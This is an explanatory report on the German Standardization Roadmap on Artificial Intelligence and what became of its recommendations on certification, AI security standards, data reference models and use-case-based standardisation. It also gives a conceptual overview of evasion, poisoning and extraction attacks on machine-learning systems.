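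People often cannot trace why a system produced a result, and more accurate models are often harder to interpret. DIN and DKE recommend documenting the data, the choice of method and the way people labelled the training examples. When several people label the same images, the kappa statistic measures how far they agree beyond chance. For the finished model, DIN and DKE point to methods such as LIME, which estimates which features mattered by varying an input and observing how the output changes. They wrote that such methods often work only on structured data, such as tables, but LIME's inventors had already applied it to text and images when they presented it in 2016. LIME's explanations are approximations, so they can help an inspector find a fault but cannot prove that there is none.

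### Product tests, process tests and monitoring

DIN and DKE wanted to combine tests of the AI system with tests of the organisation behind it. A product test checks properties of the system, either from outside by comparing inputs with outputs, or with access to its inner workings. Product tests require a uniform way to specify what the system should do, agreed metrics and approved testing tools, all of which were incomplete in 2020. For example, DIN and DKE cite a meta-study which found that metrics for how thoroughly a test covers an AI system correlated only weakly with robustness against attacks.

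A process test checks how an organisation develops and runs AI. The developers have to record why they chose a model and its metrics, how they divided the data into training and test sets, and which version of the data produced which version of the software. They also have to consider the effects on people outside the organisation. DIN and DKE thought process tests especially important for AI offered over the internet, because the provider may change the product soon after a test. A process test cannot replace the product test, because a company can carefully document every step in developing a system that is still inaccurate.

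After delivery, the manufacturer would continue to collect data from use and report faults back to the stage of development that caused them. It would also have to be able to warn customers and authorities and recall the product. Aviation already had a similar system, in which commercial aircraft transferred around 1 gigabyte of data per flight hour, partly in the air and partly at the gate. DIN and DKE recognised that AI could require very large amounts of data and left each developer to find a workable solution. For a car that films pedestrians, the solution also has to comply with data protection law.

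### What became of the programme

The federal government does not appear to have funded Trusted AI as proposed. DIN's progress report of February 2024 lists only one measure under recommendation 4, the project "Zertifizierte KI" (Certified AI). According to DIN's *Certified AI*, the state of North Rhine-Westphalia funds the project. Fraunhofer IAIS coordinates it. The partners include DIN and universities in Bonn, Cologne and Aachen, and BSI is an associated partner. The project began in March 2021 and has been extended to December 2026.

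This project was already planned when the recommendation appeared, so the recommendation had little to do with it, although DIN counts it as implementation. Fraunhofer IAIS presented the project as the first large one under a cooperation agreement with BSI, and the roadmap had already named their joint programme as the basis for Trusted AI.

The second edition of the roadmap again put a certification programme first among its main recommendations, which suggests that the first edition's call had not succeeded. By December 2024, DIN had listed two measures under this recommendation: a project called AICRIS and a draft international standard for certification bodies, ISO/IEC 42006.

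The federal government did pay for narrower work, such as KIEZ 4-0, a project on certifying AI in aviation. fortiss' *Project closure* describes it as part of the federal aviation research programme. The project ran from September 2020, two months before the roadmap was published, to December 2023 (Gannamaneni, Gala and colleagues, 2024, *KIEZ 4.0*).

The closest federal counterpart to Trusted AI came later, from MISSION KI, a federal initiative led by acatech, the national academy of science and engineering. In November 2023 the initiative named a consortium to develop quality standards for a voluntary German AI seal, according to acatech's *Mission KI* (2023). DFKI's *TrustifAI* describes the initiative's goal as a voluntary minimum standard. The quality standard was available by November 2025. In VDE's *MISSION KI*, project manager Nora Dörr recommends it particularly to start-ups and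 smaller companies with limited staff and money. OECD's *MISSION KI* lists it as a standard for low-risk AI, so it does not cover the higher-risk systems for which independent testing matters most.

Fraunhofer IAIS contributed an assessment catalogue it had launched in 2021. The catalogue covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. For each, developers analyse the risks, set targets, document their measures and argue that the measures are sufficient. Poretschkin reports in Fraunhofer IAIS (2023) that companies had tried the catalogue successfully, and offers it as a basis for MISSION KI. It gives assessors a common procedure, but an assessment's result depends heavily on the targets developers set.

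Certified AI also produced testing tools. The German science news service idw describes one for AI in factories. Users of the tool first define the range of inputs the system will receive and divide it into meaningful categories. The tool then searches this range systematically for weaknesses. For the traffic sign camera, such a search might show that most errors involve wet signs at night, a pattern that an average recognition rate would hide.

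### DIN SPEC 92006 and the testing tools

A faulty testing tool can pass a faulty AI system, so the roadmap called for criteria for evaluating and approving the tools. The second edition repeated the call, listing it as a separate need. *DIN SPEC 92006* (Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues, including Poretschkin, 2026) addresses this need by setting requirements for tools that test AI systems. DIN began the project in April 2024 and published the specification in February 2026, more than five years after the first edition.

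According to the contents list published by DIN (2026), a testing tool has to work correctly, give reproducible results and protect them against falsification. The specification also introduces "AI testing tool cards", which describe in a standard form what a tool tests and what data and model access it needs, so that buyers can compare tools.

A temporary consortium wrote the specification without the full consensus that a standard requires. The specification does not cover tests for occupational safety and health, or tools that check documentation. It addresses the quality of the tools, not the results an AI system should achieve. For example, a tool that meets the specification could reliably show that a camera reads only 13 of 40 signs, but someone else would still have to decide whether that is acceptable.

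Two related gaps have narrowed. DIN (2026) has issued DIN SPEC 92007, which sets general requirements for test data sets but does not provide the ready-made collection of traffic signs that the roadmap called for. An ISO/IEC project on quality requirements for AI, which the roadmap had also singled out, appears to have become ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems published in 2023. DIN's *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024) lists the European version.

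### ISO/IEC 42001 and what its certificate shows

The roadmap called for a management system standard for AI, which would set requirements for how an organisation is run. DIN and DKE found that existing management system standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, covered only parts of AI development and use. Different committees maintained these standards without a common timetable, so writing a new one seemed easier than adding AI to each. The international AI committee, SC 42, was already considering a proposal, and DIN and DKE were certain it would pass. They asked for money to help German experts take part.

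ISO and IEC published the result, ISO/IEC 42001, in December 2023. SC 42 made the proposal, which would probably have gone ahead without the roadmap. The roadmap's contribution was to urge Germans to take part. ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations under the standard, followed in 2025.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that an independent auditor found a working management system for AI in a defined part of an organisation. Under such a system, the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, checks its own performance and corrects problems. The certificate does not show that any particular AI system is accurate, safe or fair. A manufacturer of sign recognition cameras could hold one even if no outsider had measured its cameras' recognition rate.

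DIN and DKE criticised the European Commission's expert group on AI for not separating trust in a product from trust in the organisation that provides it. Trusted AI was supposed to provide tests for both. Companies can now obtain an internationally recognised AI certificate, but it covers only the organisation.

### The AI Act's standards and deadlines

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the standard is not harmonised under the Act. The European standards bodies are therefore writing a separate standard for the quality management system that the Act requires providers of high-risk AI to have.

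The Commission had originally asked for the standards by April 2025. Under the Act as adopted, the duties for most high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. Even the draft on risk management, from May 2026, came too late to become a finished standard by the first of these dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates until standards and other support were available, but no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

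Until the Commission cites a harmonised standard, a provider has to show directly that its system meets the general wording of the law. Recommendation 4 was meant to remove this kind of uncertainty, which is hardest on small companies without a legal department.

Even with finished standards, providers would assess their own systems for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including recruitment and credit scoring. Independent bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, and any products that already need such an assessment under other EU law. Most other providers will pay for outside certification only if their customers ask for it.

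## The proposed security standard, data models and use cases

Recommendation 2 concerns IT security, where companies in 2020 had too many standards. DIN and DKE describe an AI system as essentially an IT system, so the existing security rules apply to it. But those rules came from many industries, and none covered the weaknesses specific to AI. DIN and DKE feared that manufacturers, customers and regulators would each follow different rules.

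The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence proposed an umbrella standard that would bundle existing standards and test methods, add rules specific to AI and include a management system for IT security. Separate sub-standards would cover the needs of each industry. Auditors could certify systems against the umbrella standard.

The proposal is one paragraph long. DIN and DKE refer to section 4.4.2.3 for details, but that section compares risk assessment methods and contains no design for the standard. They do not say which existing standards the proposed one would include or which would take precedence in a conflict.

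### Safety, security and privacy

The umbrella standard would cover safety, security and privacy. Safety means that a system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. Security means protecting the system from people or other machines that could harm it, and its main goals are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Privacy concerns the lawful handling of personal data.

These goals can conflict. DIN and DKE give the example of the 2015 Germanwings crash, in which a cockpit door designed to keep terrorists out also locked out the captain, who could have saved the plane. Priorities also differ between workplaces. In a factory, availability usually comes first, because a security update that interrupts a machine can injure someone or halt production.

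The existing standards reflect these different priorities:

- ISO/IEC 27001 and 27005 deal with managing information security and its risks.
- ISO/IEC 15408, also known as the Common Criteria, deals with evaluating the security of IT products.
- IEC 62443 covers the security of industrial automation.
- IEC 61508 covers the functional safety of electronic systems.
- ISO/IEC 29134 covers privacy impact assessments.

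DIN and DKE also found that the EU Cybersecurity Act, the Machinery Directive and the German IT Security Act do not specifically address AI risks.

### Attacks that ordinary IT security does not cover

Ordinary IT security mainly keeps intruders away from programs and data. An attacker can sometimes make an AI system fail without breaking in, because its behaviour depends on what it learned and what it receives as input. The security chapter describes three main kinds of attack, illustrated here with the traffic sign camera:

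1. *Evasion.* The attacker alters an input so that the system misjudges it. A small change to a sign, hardly noticeable to a driver, could make the camera read the wrong speed limit.
2. *Poisoning.* The attacker manipulates the training data. The camera might then learn to misread one type of sign while performing well on all others.
3. *Extraction.* The attacker sends the system many inputs and studies its outputs, either to copy the model or to learn about its training data. In some cases this reveals whether a particular person's data were in the training set.

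Poisoning is especially hard to repair. Once a model has learned from bad data, developers can rarely tell which examples influenced a decision, and DIN and DKE considered it almost impossible to make a model "unlearn" them. Developers may have to retrain the model on clean data.

The German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence rates four ways of establishing trust in data to prevent poisoning. Reputation systems, which score suppliers on past behaviour, receive the lowest rating. Software that looks for signs of forgery rates slightly higher, but forgers can train their own software to defeat it. Cryptographic signatures, which let a user trace data back to the device that recorded them, receive a medium rating. A combination of signatures and a public scoring system for data sources receives the highest rating.

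DIN and DKE cite no tests for these ratings. A signature shows where data came from and that nobody has changed them since they were signed, but not that they are true. If a camera misreads an altered speed limit sign, for example, the wrong limit will still carry a valid signature.

Against the extraction of personal data, they mention differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to results. They describe it as a guarantee that one person's data have no effect on the result of certain queries. Strictly, it only limits the effect. Let *D* and *D′* be two data sets that differ in one person's data, and let *M* be the method that produces the result. For every set of possible results *S*, the method must satisfy:

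P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · P[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The number ε sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε protects people better but requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. A security standard would therefore have to set an acceptable ε for each use, or at least require developers to state and justify theirs.

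### Why robustness was hard to test

Most other defences also have drawbacks. Training a model on examples of attacks, combining several models or smoothing the inputs often makes the system slower or less accurate. These measures also offer no lasting protection. According to DIN and DKE, researchers could construct a defence for any conceivable attack, but attackers could then adapt the attack to defeat it.

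Testers also lacked a good measure of robustness. They often measure the share of conventional software's code that their tests run, known as coverage, and can similarly measure the share of a neural network's neurons that the tests activate. The meta-study on test metrics found that neuron coverage is a weak indicator of robustness. A developer could activate nearly every neuron and still miss the input that deceives the system, so a minimum coverage of 90%, for example, would be poor evidence of security.

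An alternative is a security evaluation curve, which plots a model's accuracy against the strength of the attack. The sign camera might correctly read 95% of unaltered signs, 90% under a weak attack and 40% under a strong one. The curve is more informative than a single score, but it requires a way to measure attack strength. For images, DIN and DKE knew of no metric that could distinguish genuine from manipulated inputs as a human would.

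The roadmap calls for research into formal guarantees of robustness and suggests that better metrics could eventually support standards. The need for this research weakens recommendation 2, which calls for a standard that auditors could test and certify against. In 2020 an auditor could check whether a company had documented its data sources and controlled access to its model, but not whether the model would withstand a new attack.

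### Rating the security risk

The section on risk assessment lists many schemes that companies might have to follow. Their scales differ in length and measure different things.

| Scheme | Levels | What the levels describe |
|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Commission's pyramid | 5 | Potential for harm |
| European Commission's White Paper | 2 | High-risk AI and all other AI |
| EU Cybersecurity Act | 3 | Assurance that a product can resist attacks |
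| IEC 61508 | 4 | Reliability of safety functions |
| ISO/IEC 15408 | 7 | Trust in a product's security, based on evaluation |
| DIN SPEC 92001 | 2 | Low and high risk |

A company cannot convert one standard's scale into another's. Level 4 of IEC 61508, for instance, does not measure how well a product resists attackers. DIN and DKE wanted common criteria that each industry could then refine, and this is one of the better arguments for an umbrella standard.

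The roadmap uses Krafft and Zweig's matrix instead of the pyramid, on the grounds that standards usually assess risk with a matrix. The matrix suits IT security poorly because neither axis reflects how likely an attack is or how skilled the attacker would have to be. A film recommendation service could be in the lowest class because viewers can ignore bad suggestions, yet an attacker who extracted their viewing histories could learn about their health or sexuality.

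### One new standard or many revised ones

The best argument for an umbrella standard is that several companies can contribute to one AI product. In an example in the security chapter, a manufacturer trains a general image recognition system, an integrator adapts it to road signs, another company trains it further and installs it in vehicles, and a cloud provider hosts the software. A weakness from the first step can remain through all the later ones, and each company may follow different security rules. With one common standard, every buyer in the chain could ask its supplier for the same evidence. Small companies without security specialists would also have a single place to start.

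Revising existing standards has advantages too. Auditors and engineers already know them, and some problems can be solved only by revising them. The industrial automation group reported that many people misread IEC 61508 as a ban on AI from safety integrity level 2 upwards, and it called a revision "absolutely necessary". A new standard would leave the misleading passage in place and add another document to a collection that DIN and DKE already considered confusing.

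The security chapter lists 14 needs, but the umbrella standard is not explicitly among them. The first need is to examine existing standards, procedures and laws so that experts can extend them to AI. The third concerns risk management for AI, which could have its own standard in the ISO/IEC 27000 family or be covered by a supplement to ISO/IEC 27005. Another is to add to existing standards for secure software development.

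Most of the remaining needs could be met in either form. They include security criteria for training methods, proof of where data came from, a verifiable identity for algorithms and a common taxonomy of attacks and defences. Another concerns computing power, since an attacker who slows a real-time system can make its result arrive too late.

A combination of one shared security standard and changes to existing safety rules would probably work best. The new kinds of attack are similar across industries, so one standard could describe them and set common controls. Safety rules depend on the machine and its surroundings, so the committees that maintain them would have to make the changes. DIN has begun work on existing rules, with pilot projects on whether standards in the automotive industry, medicine and mechanical engineering are suitable for AI.

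### AI security standards since 2020

No single standard now covers everything in recommendation 2, but four documents cover parts of it. In February 2024 DIN assigned the recommendation to its IT security committee without naming a document or project. The roadmap's second edition, by DIN and DKE, does not include it among its six main recommendations.

The first came from the BSI, which published its AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue, AIC4, in February 2021. It follows the umbrella idea on a small scale: providers must meet the BSI's general criteria for cloud security and additional ones for AI, covering subjects such as robustness, data quality and bias, and independent auditors can check both. But the catalogue is not a consensus standard and covers only cloud services that use machine learning. It appeared less than three months after the roadmap, so the BSI must have started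 work on it before the roadmap was published.

On security, ETSI came closest to what the roadmap proposed. It published baseline requirements for AI models and systems in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later as a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard grew out of a British government code of practice rather than the German proposal. Its requirements follow 13 principles and cover a system from design to the end of its life. They assign duties to developers, operators and those responsible for data, which addresses the roadmap's concern about products that pass through several companies. The standard applies across industries, but it does not combine security rules with those on functional safety and privacy.

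SC 27, the ISO and IEC security committee, took up ISO/IEC 27090, which deals with security threats to AI systems. It belongs to the ISO/IEC 27000 family, as proposed under the third need, but it gives guidance rather than requirements, so it cannot provide the certifiable basis that DIN and DKE wanted. A companion project, ISO/IEC 27091, deals with privacy.

The fourth document is prEN 18282, a European cybersecurity standard drafted for the AI Act. The Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attacks, including poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, which closely match the roadmap's three kinds of attack. If the Commission cites the finished standard, it will have a legal effect under the Act that the other three documents lack. It will not be a basic standard for all AI, because the requirement applies only to high-risk systems. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea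 publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission has cited EN 18286, which covers quality management for high-risk systems and cannot replace a cybersecurity standard.

A company that sells a high-risk AI system through the cloud may have to compare several sets of security requirements. This resembles the situation that recommendation 2 was supposed to end, except that the requirements now at least deal with AI.

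### Data reference models

In Recommendation 1, DIN and DKE proposed a programme to create a data reference model for each field. Each model would describe the basic types of data, their structure and how they relate to each other. Much of German industry consists of small and medium-sized companies that have to work together to make a product, and their AI systems can cooperate automatically only if they exchange data that each can interpret.

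The roadmap's example is a factory with machines from several makers that use different terms. An ontology can link these terms. It is a formal description of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, written so that software can process it. Companies can write ontologies in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a World Wide Web Consortium standard.

The following case is illustrative. One maker calls a value "spindle speed" and another calls it "rotation rate":

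1. Each maker describes its terms in OWL, including which part of the machine a value belongs to.
2. An engineer links both terms to the same concept in a shared ontology.
3. When a planning system asks for the speed of every spindle, software uses these links to find the value on both machines.

A shared model saves a lot of work. If 20 makers each link their terms to the model once, they need 20 links, whereas a separate translation for every pair of makers would require 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 translations.

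The links are not enough if one machine reports revolutions per minute and the other revolutions per second. OWL can mark two terms as equivalent, but it does not convert 50 revolutions per second into 3,000 per minute. A reference model would therefore also have to set standard units or provide rules for converting between them.

The example also shows why a common language does not guarantee common terms. According to DIN and DKE, many companies had already used OWL to specify their own terminology. They still had to agree on a shared one, which is harder because every company would prefer its own terms. The roadmap does not explain how the programme would achieve this agreement. It refers to the section on Trusted AI for the programme's principles, but that section deals with testing and does not discuss data models.

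The industrial automation group also noted that engineers may not know in advance whether two machines' digital models will work together, even when the machines use the same terms. The group wanted models to include a description of which elements can change and how they interact with others. It also cited the administration shell, a digital description of a machine that stores its properties, current state and capabilities, and gives other systems access to them. IEC published the first part of an international standard for the shell, IEC 63278-1, in December 2023. This is probably the closest thing to a reference model for factories, but the industry initiative Plattform Industrie 4.0 was already developing the shell before the roadmap appeared.

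DIN assigned recommendation 1 to the joint AI committee, again without naming a document. The idea lasted longer than the umbrella standard, since two of the second edition's six main recommendations concern data. DIN lists the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for one of these; parts of the series were in progress in 2020. These standards can help a company judge whether its data are good enough for machine learning, but they do not define a common vocabulary for two machine makers. DIN also lists a project on metadata for traffic scenes in automated driving, which is closer to the original proposal but limited to one field.

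### Deriving standards from use cases

A use case describes a particular application, such as predicting when a machine part will fail. In recommendation 5, DIN and DKE argued that the usual way of writing standards does not always suit AI, because the technology changes quickly and companies combine and adapt methods for each application. They therefore recommended that committees start from use cases and test each draft on them.

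For failure prediction, a detailed use case might show that a machine's maker and its owner record vibration in different formats, and that "likely to fail soon" means within a day to one company and within a month to another. A draft standard could set a common format and require each prediction to include a probability and a time period. A trial in two factories would then show whether maintenance staff could plan repairs with this information.

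Section 4.5.2.2 reports that experts examined existing collections of use cases in manufacturing and found most of the use cases too short and general to yield any requirements for standards. Some did not explain what AI added to conventional methods, or why the problem needed AI. One collection largely covered production planning, production and product service, but not product design or sales.

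The group's solution was to describe use cases in more detail, at about 20 pages each. It also wanted criteria for what counts as an AI use case, and a check of existing collections before anyone wrote new use cases. At least seven of the needs in the industrial chapter concern use cases themselves. So far, the exercise had mainly produced advice on how to write better use cases, which is useful preparation but weak evidence that the method leads to better standards.

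The method also depends on who supplies the cases. Companies may keep their most valuable applications secret, and a large company can more easily spare an engineer to write 20 pages. A standard based on a few such cases could fit the products of the companies that supplied them better than those of competitors. Testing drafts on other companies' applications would reduce this risk.

DIN names ISO/IEC TR 24030, a collection of AI use cases from many fields, as the measure for recommendation 5. The roadmap had already listed it as a draft, and ISO and IEC published it in 2021. The technical report gives standards committees examples to work from, but it does not include tests of draft standards on the applications it describes. DIN's measure therefore covers the collection of use cases but not the repeated testing, which DIN and DKE had made central to the recommendation.
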